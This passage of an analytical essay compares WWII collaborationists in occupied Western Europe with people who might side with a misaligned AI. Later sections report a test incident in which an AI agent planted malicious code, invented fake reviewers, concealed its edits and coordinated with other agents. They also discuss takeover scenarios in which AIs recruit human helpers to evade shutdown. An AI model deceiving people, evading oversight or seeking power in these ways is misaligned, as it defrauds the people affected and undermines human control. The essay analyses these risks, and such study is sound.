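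The economists replied that such mixing should make their estimate smaller than the true effect, because it blurs the difference between the two groups. Gelman accepts that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But he adds that a weaker signal is easier to confuse with other differences between regions, so finding one despite the mixing does not make the evidence stronger.

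The historians also distrust the list because little is known about its origin and it can't be complete, since it names only 9,403 PPF members, far fewer than the party had. The gaps would matter little if names were missing at random. But if the compilers had better informants in some regions, towns there could have more collaborators on the list without having had more collaborators. The other lists give a similar result, which partly answers this objection, though they may have gaps in the same places.

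Gelman also doubts the result because towns with the same war record form large blocks on a map, which leaves the study with far fewer independent comparisons than its 34,947 municipalities suggest. The study's appendix allows for similarities between towns up to 250 kilometres apart. In the most cautious version, the margin of error runs from about 1 to 13 per cent. David Weakliem, whom Gelman also cites, concludes that the evidence for an effect on collaboration is weak at best.

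Election results avoid the problem of the list, and they show a similar difference. According to the published article, the right's vote in the first round of the 1936 election was 7.7 per cent higher in towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun. This makes it more likely that the two groups of towns really diverged politically, but it does not show that Verdun was the cause, because the blocks on the map could have differed in other ways between 1916 and 1936.

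#### What the towns suggest about isolation

If the effect is real, some collaborationists were responding to opinions that were respectable in their town. Cagé and colleagues argue that Verdun veterans gave Pétain's authoritarian views a credibility that ordinary politicians could not. Many of the extra collaborators must have been people other than the veterans, since the youngest conscripts of 1914 were in their late forties by 1940 and the average milicien was 30. They were more likely to be the veterans' sons and neighbours. The veterans' influence on them would be hard to explain if collaborationists had generally been cut off from local life.

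But town averages can't show which residents joined. A town with many admirers of Pétain might produce a few more collaborators, and those few might still be its most isolated residents. The effect is also small, so even on the study's own figures most collaboration had other causes. The study is modest evidence against isolation as a general explanation, and weaker evidence than the Danish register, which describes individuals.

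It does fit the career of Joseph Darnand, the leader of the Milice. He joined the army early, in February 1916, and his regiment soon went to Verdun under Pétain. Pétain personally gave him a medal in 1918, and between the wars he was active in several veterans' organisations.

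## What use were so few people to Germany?

Party members were most useful to Germany in town halls and police forces, where a few people could affect the lives of many. As soldiers they added little to the German army. They also caused problems for Germany, because officials who were willing to deal with the Germans sometimes refused to serve alongside Nazis from their own country, and Norwegian teachers rebelled when Quisling's party tried to take over their schools.

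### The posts they held

In Norway, nine of the thirteen ministers in Terboven's governing council belonged to Nasjonal Samling (NS). *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) compares how Norwegian teachers, policemen and ministry officials responded to the occupation. It finds that Terboven had little faith in NS and gave it a role only because Hitler insisted. The party had less freedom in fields that mattered more to Germany, and no NS member led any of the economic ministries until February 1942.

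In Belgium, party members gained most of their posts in local government. About a third of the country's 2,617 mayors fled during the invasion, according to Meyers's *Burgemeesters, schepenen en gemeentelijke administraties*. In March 1941 the Germans ordered public officials to retire at 60, which applied to 980 mayors. Gérard Romsée, a VNV member who had become head of the Interior Ministry, could now appoint replacements without consulting the local council. In December 1941 a VNV paper for party officials proudly reported that Flanders had gained 430 new mayors since January, 232 of them party members.

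In August 1943 the SS intelligence service classified the politics of 1,074 Flemish mayors:

| Politics | Mayors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VNV | 594 | 55% |
| Pro-British | 303 | 28% |
| Neutral | 170 | 16% |
| SS | 7 | 1% |

Reeder, of the German military administration, counted only 478 VNV mayors that summer. By either count, the VNV ran roughly half of the municipalities in Flanders, though about 1 per cent of Flemings belonged to it. About one member in 40 was a mayor or an alderman.

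The total number of Rexist mayors is harder to give because, when Meyers wrote, nobody had studied the changes of mayor across the whole occupation in depth. Rexists ran the industrial city of Charleroi and became governors of the provinces of Brabant and Luxembourg.

In the Netherlands, many NSB members became mayors or senior civil servants, according to the Anne Frank House's *National Socialist Movement*. *Nederlandse SS opgericht* reports that in September 1940 Hitler consoled Mussert, who had expected more, by saying that Seyss-Inquart's task was to prepare the way for the NSB to take power, but the party never did.

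In *Mayoral Collaboration under Nazi Occupation*, Wouters (2017) compares Belgium, the Netherlands and northern France, and finds that Belgian and Dutch Nazi mayors had a rather weak grip on their administrations. They affected their communities more by giving the Germans information about local people.

Belgian mayors were responsible for ration stamps and population lists, which became much more sensitive in October 1942, when Germany introduced compulsory labour. A mayor could use the lists to help the Germans or the people hiding from them. Marcel Bourguignon, the mayor of Gros-Fays, a village of 351 people, supplied false papers to the local resistance. He worried that issuing so many documents from a small village would attract attention, so he invented a second village, Haricourt, and appointed himself its mayor. The Gestapo did not find out until May 1944.

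### What convinced supporters would do

Many officials who disliked the Nazis still carried out German orders, but they might warn the person they were about to arrest, as some Norwegian policemen warned Jews. A convinced supporter was less likely to give such a warning and more likely to report a colleague who did.

This made organised refusal difficult even where most of the staff opposed the occupation. Only 3.5 per cent of Norway's pre-occupation ministry officials joined NS, so the party relied on new appointments. After NS took over the Ministry of Supplies in 1942, strong collective resistance survived only in departments that had kept their old heads. Elsewhere in the ministry, opponents worked secretly or alone.

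The Norwegian police were less protected from the party. By January 1941, 30 per cent of policemen had joined NS, often under pressure from superiors and colleagues. Much could depend on one man. A month earlier, the Kristiansand chief of police, Christian Rynning-Tønnesen, had resigned rather than cooperate closely with the party's militia, and 61 of his 64 men had resigned with him. The authorities removed him, and without a leader the men went back to work.

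New agencies gave convinced supporters another role, because the Germans could choose the staff from the start. One agency in Amsterdam registered and cleared the household goods of deported Jews. In March 1943 the Germans began paying 7.50 guilders for every Jew found in hiding, and a department of the agency under Willem Henneicke, a former car mechanic, began hunting them. According to tweedewereldoorlog.nl's *Betrayer's Bounty*, this "Henneicke Column" had 25 full-time employees and arrested between 8,000 and 9,000 Jews by October. EHRI's *Kolonne Henneicke* puts the group at more than 50 men, perhaps because it counts part-time helpers. Even 50 men would have been fewer than one in a thousand NSB members.

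Nearly all the staff were recruited through the employment office's files, and the only condition was NSB membership, according to TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says* describes a book about them by the historian Ad van Liempt, who thinks they acted out of greed and hatred of Jews. They earned about 15 guilders a week before bounties. If 50 men had shared the bounties for 8,500 arrests over six months, each would have received nearly 50 guilders more a week. Money clearly mattered, but van Liempt also finds that the men knew their victims would probably be killed.

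Special units of the Dutch police did similar work. Van Liempt told Israel National News that the police chose only their most motivated men for these units, almost all of them NSB members. One policeman said the work was not for him. In a letter to Himmler of 24 September 1942, translated in EHRI's *Report on the deportation of Dutch Jews*, Rauter praised new Dutch police units for arresting hundreds of Jews "day and night" but complained that some policemen were looting.

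Van Liempt estimates that specialist hunters, including Henneicke's men, arrested about 15,000 Jews. Of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis counted as full Jews, 27 per cent survived. Some of the people the specialists caught later escaped, so they arrested at most about one in seven of those who died.

Much of the larger deportation relied on ordinary Dutch institutions. In his letter, Rauter describes population registries checking who was in a mixed marriage. He also mentions about 7,000 Jews in labour camps under the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs, and he planned to seize those camps in a single day. The Germans needed the hunters mainly to find Jews in hiding, because the registries could no longer locate them and reluctant policemen had little reason to try.

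### Why Germany often chose other partners

Germany did not need local Nazis where the existing government gave it what it wanted. In Denmark, Djursaa writes, the elected government cooperated enough for Germany to keep its troops there to a minimum. The Germans took Frits Clausen seriously as a possible puppet leader but never appointed him, even after the government stopped functioning in August 1943.

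Germany had also planned a peaceful occupation of Norway with few troops. Quisling had too few followers to help much with this, and the Germans dropped him within days of his coup in April 1940. After they brought NS back in September, they still preferred experts to party members for running the economy.

Carlo Otte, who ran the economics department in Terboven's administration, was a convinced Nazi and an SS member, but he worked with non-political businessmen and officials. Opponents of NS could sometimes get German help against the party's demands. In autumn 1943 the German official responsible for food and agriculture warned Terboven that NS attacks on civil servants outside the party could have disastrous effects.

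In Belgium the Germans had stronger reasons to replace the old officials. In July 1940 only 176 of the 2,617 municipalities had answered a survey of food stocks, most of them after several reminders. Reeder blamed the part-time mayors of small municipalities, who he thought could not handle their wartime duties. He also wanted to remove politically unreliable mayors, so his complaints about competence may have been partly an excuse.

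Some established officials openly refused to cooperate. The mayor of Brussels, Joseph Van de Meulebroeck, would not work with the Rexists and VNV members who were due to replace his older aldermen in June 1941. He put up posters declaring himself the city's only lawful mayor. The Germans arrested him and fined the city five million francs.

Local Nazis could also help Germany because they were likely to replace officials who resigned. In August 1943 resisters in the Norwegian police asked the resistance leadership whether opponents of Nazism should resign. The leaders told them to stay, even though they would have to carry out some illegitimate orders, because a police force made up of Nazis would be worse. Fear of NS thus kept experienced policemen working under German control. The benefit to Germany was mixed, because some of these men used their positions to help the resistance. Danish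 ministers may have had similar reasons for keeping Clausen out of power.

### The cost of unpopular allies

An occupier needs routine obedience from thousands of people who do not share its aims. Officials obey more readily if they believe they are only keeping order or feeding the public. Once a party widely regarded as treasonous gives the orders, obeying looks more like taking sides, and the occupier may lose more cooperation than the party can replace.

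Hetland and colleagues describe a similar case in Norway. When Terboven destroyed the country's political system in September 1940, he violated the Hague Convention on the laws of war, and so could no longer cite it to justify his demands. The resistance organiser Tore Gjelsvik said that Terboven had "cleared the air", and most Norwegians considered it treason to take political office under him.

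The first example came in November 1940, when the NS-run education ministry demanded a declaration of loyalty from every teacher and huge numbers refused. Germany was still winning the war, so the teachers were not just preparing for its defeat.

The teachers had wider support in February 1942, when Quisling's new government tried to force them and their pupils into party organisations. The state church and tens of thousands of parents backed their refusal. The German Security Police arrested about 1,100 teachers and deported more than 500 of them. Most of those deported eventually signed a statement that they had joined the new teachers' union, but by autumn NS had abandoned most of its plans for the schools.

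Alfred Huhnhäuser, the official in charge of schools in Terboven's administration, had wanted to win over respected teachers gradually. He considered the NS leaders amateurs and thought their aggression was doing harm. The protests support his view, though many teachers strongly believed in democracy and might have rejected a more patient approach too.

The protests probably harmed Quisling more than they harmed Germany. Terboven had left the schools to NS because he thought they were unimportant, and he intervened when the protests threatened public order. Few Norwegians dared to challenge the Germans directly. The police, whom the SS supervised much more closely, kept making arrests for the Germans, including arrests of Jews.

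In Antwerp, a major port, local Nazis drove out officials whom the Germans had found useful. Leo Delwaide, a Catholic politician, had been acting mayor since the invasion and had helped the Germans merge the city with its suburbs. The VNV demanded half the seats on the new city's executive, but settled for five of the thirteen after Delwaide and his colleagues threatened to resign.

In 1943 Flemish volunteers from the Eastern Front wrecked Delwaide's home because he had sent his secretary to receive them instead of going himself. He resigned, then changed his mind when the German command banned the volunteers from acting on their own authority. He left for good in January 1944, along with the remaining pre-war aldermen, when Flemish Waffen-SS men wanted to hold a farewell party in the town hall. By then Germany was losing, so he may have welcomed a reason to go. A VNV man replaced him.

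The hostility also made it harder to find new mayors in Belgium. Resisters killed the Rexist mayor of Charleroi in November 1942 and his successor in August 1944. New appointees received death threats, and some accepted a post and then withdrew at once. In the later years, hardly anyone but collaborationists would accept.

The disadvantages of local Nazis probably mattered less to Germany as the war turned against it, because established officials were becoming less cooperative. Wouters dates the change among mayors to the winter of 1942–43, when they began to put local interests first and work against central policies. In August 1943 the Germans arrested nearly 500 Norwegian policemen, over a tenth of the force, because they feared the police would help an Allied invasion. In France the Milice took over some of the work the ordinary police no longer wanted to do. Party members were still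 unpopular, but they had more reason than other officials to fear a German defeat.

### The volunteers' military value

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with about three million soldiers. The 65,000 to 70,000 western Europeans who enlisted over the whole war would have made up about 2 per cent of that force, and they were never all at the front at once. Germany kept between 100,000 and 400,000 soldiers in Norway. Even at its smallest, that garrison outnumbered the volunteers from all five occupied countries and was more than sixteen times the number of Norwegians who enlisted.

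Some units fought hard, and the LVF's operations against partisans may have freed German soldiers for the front. But the national legions usually fielded only one or two thousand men, too few to change the course of the war. Recruitment also took activists away from parties that needed them at home, such as Rex.

Bundgård Christensen and colleagues argue that the SS recruited Germanic volunteers mainly for political reasons. In September 1941, Rauter told Himmler that 5,000 Dutch SS men would end his worries about the country's future. That was about one Dutch person in 1,800. A force that small could not have controlled the country by itself, but with German troops behind it, it might have supplied enough reliable men for important posts in the police and the administration.

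The SS eventually recruited more than four times as many Dutchmen as Rauter had asked for. But it sent most of them to fight, so they could not help him control the Netherlands, and thousands never came back. His plan depended on Germany winning the war soon enough for the survivors to return home and take power.

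## What does this suggest about people who would side with a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims that conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Some writers on AI risk fear that a capable enough system could try to take power from humans, and that some people would help it. The collaborationists are one possible guide to those people, since they also helped a power that most of their neighbours wanted to lose. Their history suggests that a hostile AI would have few committed allies, but that they could do a lot of harm in the right jobs. We can't use it to predict how many there would be, because the number of collaborationists depended heavily on how Germany ran each occupation.

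### Different kinds of helper

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky considers how AIs that had turned against humanity could avoid being shut down. For example, they could recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realise that AIs were using it as a headquarters. Karnofsky thinks AIs could recruit these helpers through manipulation, deception, threats or a sincere promise to treat them better once the AIs were in charge.

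None of these methods requires anyone to believe in the AI's cause. Even the sincere promise is an offer of a reward, and someone might accept it because they expect the AI to win, just as some Norwegians joined Nasjonal Samling in the autumn of 1940 because they expected Germany to win. A committed ally, by contrast, knows whom they are helping and wants that side to win.

| Helper | Knows whom they are helping? | Wants that side to win? | Wartime example |
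|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Yes | A convinced Nazi who joined the Waffen-SS |
| Paid | Usually | Not necessarily | A Milice guard who joined for the wages |
| Coerced | Usually | No | A labourer whom SS recruiters threatened |
| Deceived | No | No | A labourer who did not know what he was signing |

The categories overlap, as they did in the war, when many volunteers had both political and personal motives. They still matter because the wartime evidence is mostly about people who knew they were helping Germany, so it is little help in estimating how many people an AI could trick.

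### People who would welcome replacement

The closest thing to a pro-AI movement today is successionism, the view that AI should, or inevitably will, replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. Its supporters have held at least two symposia called "Worthy Successor". According to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants advanced AI to become so wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it determine the future of life.

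The other symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article of May 2026. His reply suggests that even the movement's organiser thought it had few supporters.

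Some people with similar views are influential in AI research. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has called succession to AI inevitable and said that "we should not resist" it. The writer David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to extracts from Price's essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Landymore's article on the same essay is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which overstates these remarks, because Sutton spoke openly and accepted the outcome without saying he hoped for it.

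It is also very different from helping a particular AI to seize power. Many successionists would accept a successor only if it met their conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* says it would be a great loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe, and is more willing to accept AIs that are clearly separate individuals. *Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression, without data, that a large part of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by AI, but only by a "sufficiently aligned" one. A misaligned AI would not meet that condition.

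A person could therefore be a sincere successionist and still fight the first AI that tried to take over. Similarly, in Belgium, the Légion Nationale shared much of Rex's authoritarian outlook but regarded enlisting with the Germans as treason.

People can also become attached to an AI without having any theory about the future. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideas might spread, claims that some personas of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o already persuade users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, but it does not say how many users have done so. Campaigning for an AI's rights is also weak evidence that someone would help it against humans, since they may simply believe that it can suffer.

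### What surveys have asked

Surveys show that many people fear AI, but they give little indication of how many would side with it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 per cent of participants in a 2023 survey agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". About 72 per cent agreed that AI safety was one of the most important issues in the world.

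In the same research, participants tended to support basic protections for AIs, but tended to disagree that they would consider joining a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. Joining a legal demonstration is a far smaller commitment than treason. Support also shrank as the commitment grew in occupied Denmark, where more people voted for the Danish Nazis than joined them, and fewer still fought for Germany.

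*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closer to the question. Its 1,100 participants rated statements about what AI might do within ten years. The average rating for "destroys humanity" was −43.4 per cent, where zero is neutral. Oddly, they rated AI that "supervises our private life" slightly more negatively, at −50.6 per cent. On average, participants thought extinction unlikely, so some may have found it too far-fetched to take seriously.

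An average can't show how many people approved. It would be almost the same if everyone had given a moderately negative answer or if 28 per cent had chosen the most positive answer and everyone else the most negative, although the second case is very unlikely. Neither survey asked people whether they would help an AI that was trying to take power. Even if one had, a hypothetical answer would be weak evidence of what people would do.

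### A case of deception in 2026

In July 2026, an AI system tried to get help from a person by deceiving him. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving AI agents cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed them internet access and switched off safeguards against malicious activity. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

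According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of those runs, and 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get into its target by adding malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and invented several people to vouch for it.

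The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes how one fake account said it had checked the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

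This is evidence that an AI agent may try to manipulate people without being instructed to, but not evidence about committed allies, because the agent never asked anyone to take its side. The maintainer thought he was dealing with other programmers, so if he had accepted the code, he would have been a victim of fraud. His refusal does not show that people would be loyal to humanity either, since any careful maintainer would reject malicious code from a human. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the assigned task.

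### Why wartime membership is not a forecast

It is tempting to take the share of people who joined a collaborationist party and apply it to a modern population. The result depends almost entirely on which share one chooses. For a country of 100 million people, the calculation gives:

| Party and date | Share of the population | Equivalent in a country of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nasjonal Samling, 1939 | 0.08% | About 83,000 |
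| PPF and RNP, wartime peak | 0.125% | About 125,000 |
| Nasjonal Samling, late 1943 | 1.4% | About 1.4 million |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest, though both are for the same party in the same country, four years apart. The occupation had made the party a route to public office, but Norwegians had not become 17 times more sympathetic to fascism. The membership rate therefore depends as much on the occupation as on the people living under it, and nobody knows what the equivalent conditions would be for an AI.

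Nor does the largest figure measure committed allies, since it includes passive members and careerists.

### Four inferences from the history

The history does support some broader expectations. No source tests them on AI, so all four are inferences by analogy.

Committed allies of a misaligned AI would probably be a small minority. Collaborationist parties stayed small in all five countries, even where they controlled jobs, and the Danish Nazis did badly even in a secret ballot. But some of these movements, such as Rex, had done much better before the war, when supporting them did not yet mean helping an occupier. A pro-AI party might also win many votes while its cause looked peaceful, and we can't easily predict how many of its supporters would stay if an AI turned violent.

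The first people to side with a misaligned AI would probably belong to existing movements or have existing grievances. The VNV built on an old Flemish grievance, and the Danish Nazis mostly recruited people who already sympathised with them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* similarly argues that ideologies seldom consist of new ideas, and that successionism could draw on guilt about the environment, opposition to prejudice against other species, faith in progress and the wish to be on the winning side. People who build AI while fearing its risks may find successionism especially attractive, because it makes them look like heroes.

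One commenter on that essay objects that someone could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement. The objection is fair, because explaining why an idea appeals to people does not show that it is false or that it will spread. Most wartime members of Nasjonal Samling had joined only after the invasion, and most of the VNV's pre-war voters never joined the party during the occupation. If the same pattern held, a list of today's successionists would miss most of a misaligned AI's future allies and include many people who would refuse to help it.

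People who sided with a misaligned AI would also be likely to quarrel with each other. Doriot and Déat competed to lead French fascism, and the VNV and DeVlag disagreed about whether Flanders should stay separate from Germany. Successionists already disagree about what should replace humanity. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* contrasts people who want to maximise some quantity, such as intelligence, with someone who would replace every human with a copy of a particular chatbot. These two kinds of successionist would have little reason to support the same AI.

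This inference is weaker than the first two. Much of the wartime quarrelling was over offices and money, and rival German agencies encouraged it. A single AI might have no such rivalries, and it could keep its helpers from knowing about each other. If several AIs competed for power, the parallel would be closer. Collaborationists were also dangerous despite their quarrels. The French parties were still divided in 1944, when PPF members and the Milice were killing resisters separately.

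Finally, the jobs held by a misaligned AI's allies would probably matter more than their number. The VNV was small but ran much of Flemish local government, and a few dozen men in Amsterdam caught thousands of Jews in hiding. In AI, important decisions may rest with even fewer people. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, she argues that so few people can build the most advanced systems that their personal beliefs strongly influence decisions that could affect everyone. An engineer who could disable monitoring, for example, might help a hostile AI more than a million sympathisers who could not.

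The main problem with this parallel is how the collaborationists got their jobs. Germany had already conquered the country, so it could replace a mayor with a party member. An AI that had not yet taken power couldn't appoint anyone, so it would have to recruit people who already held the right positions. The Germans had little success with this in Norway's ministries, where few existing officials joined the party.

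### What could change the number

#### National loyalty

Patriotism kept many people from joining the Germans, including some who shared their politics. No AI has invaded anyone's country, so there may be no equivalent barrier to helping one. Loyalty to humanity might hold people back instead, but nobody has tested how strong that loyalty is when it conflicts with a grievance or an attachment to a particular AI.

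But nationalism also gave some people a reason to collaborate, because they could believe that their own people would do well in a German Europe. An AI that openly planned to kill everyone would not face national loyalty as a barrier, but it would lose some recruits because it could not offer that hope. An AI that promised to rule humans well might do better. So it is unclear whether the absence of national loyalty would give an AI more allies.

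#### Persuasion

Wartime recruiters relied on newspapers, rallies and personal contacts, while an AI could hold a separate conversation with each potential recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such conversations can be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

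Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Of the people who opposed a policy before discussing it with an AI, 48 per cent supported it afterwards.

AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can persuade individuals, but not that it does so by tailoring its arguments to them. The participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones, which would help an AI that lied.

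But the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give. An AI that talked to someone every day might sustain the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world importance of such conversations may depend on how often people have them.

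Agreeing with a policy in a paid survey is also much easier than betraying other people. The Waffen-SS accepted only about one Dane for every seven who voted for the Danish Nazis in 1943, even though those voters had already sided with Germany. The study gives good reason to expect that AI could win more sympathisers than wartime recruiters did, but we don't know whether it could turn a higher share of them into committed allies.

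#### No occupier to join

Someone who wanted to help Germany in 1941 could easily find a party office and join. Membership gave them a badge, meetings, companions and perhaps a job. A hostile AI might offer none of this, especially if it was trying to hide. People with the social or practical motives that led some to join the wartime parties would then have nothing to join, which should reduce the number of people who side with the AI.

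But secrecy would also remove some obstacles. A person could help an AI from a computer at home without anyone knowing, so the disapproval of customers or employers wouldn't deter them. There would also be no backlash like the one Quisling caused in Norwegian schools, because people wouldn't know there were collaborators to resist.

The timing of support may matter most. Nasjonal Samling grew fastest after Germany had conquered Norway and most of Western Europe. If people responded to an AI in the same way, most of its allies would come forward only once it appeared to be winning, when it would need them least. Before that, an AI that hid its aims could have many helpers, but few would be committed allies because most would not know what those aims were.

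### Would an AI need committed allies at all?

There is a strong case that a misaligned AI would not need human supporters. Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. A group that size would not depend on a few thousand human enthusiasts. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much computing power it takes to train and run such a system, but the number of copies could be far smaller and still exceed any plausible number of committed human allies.

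Copies of an AI might also be easier to recruit than people. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the same test, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed the instructions. This cooperation didn't require any human to believe in a cause, but the agents were all working on the same kind of task, so it does not show that AIs would join a rebellion together.

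People might also hand power to a misaligned AI without taking its side. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* imagines humans giving AIs control of the economy before discovering that the AIs are misaligned, or knowing they are and not caring. It compares this to medieval lords, who probably didn't think their serfs loved them but relied on their labour anyway. Germany similarly got far more help from Danish ministers and Dutch population registries than from the Danish and Dutch Nazis, and most of the officials involved did not want Germany to win.

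The wartime record does suggest that an AI might still want believers for work that requires secrecy. Ordinary officials kept the occupation running, but they might warn the person they were about to arrest. A landlord who discovered that an AI was using his building could call the police, and so could an employee who had taken the AI's money and then become frightened. A committed ally would be less likely to do so, which would matter most while humans could still shut the AI down.
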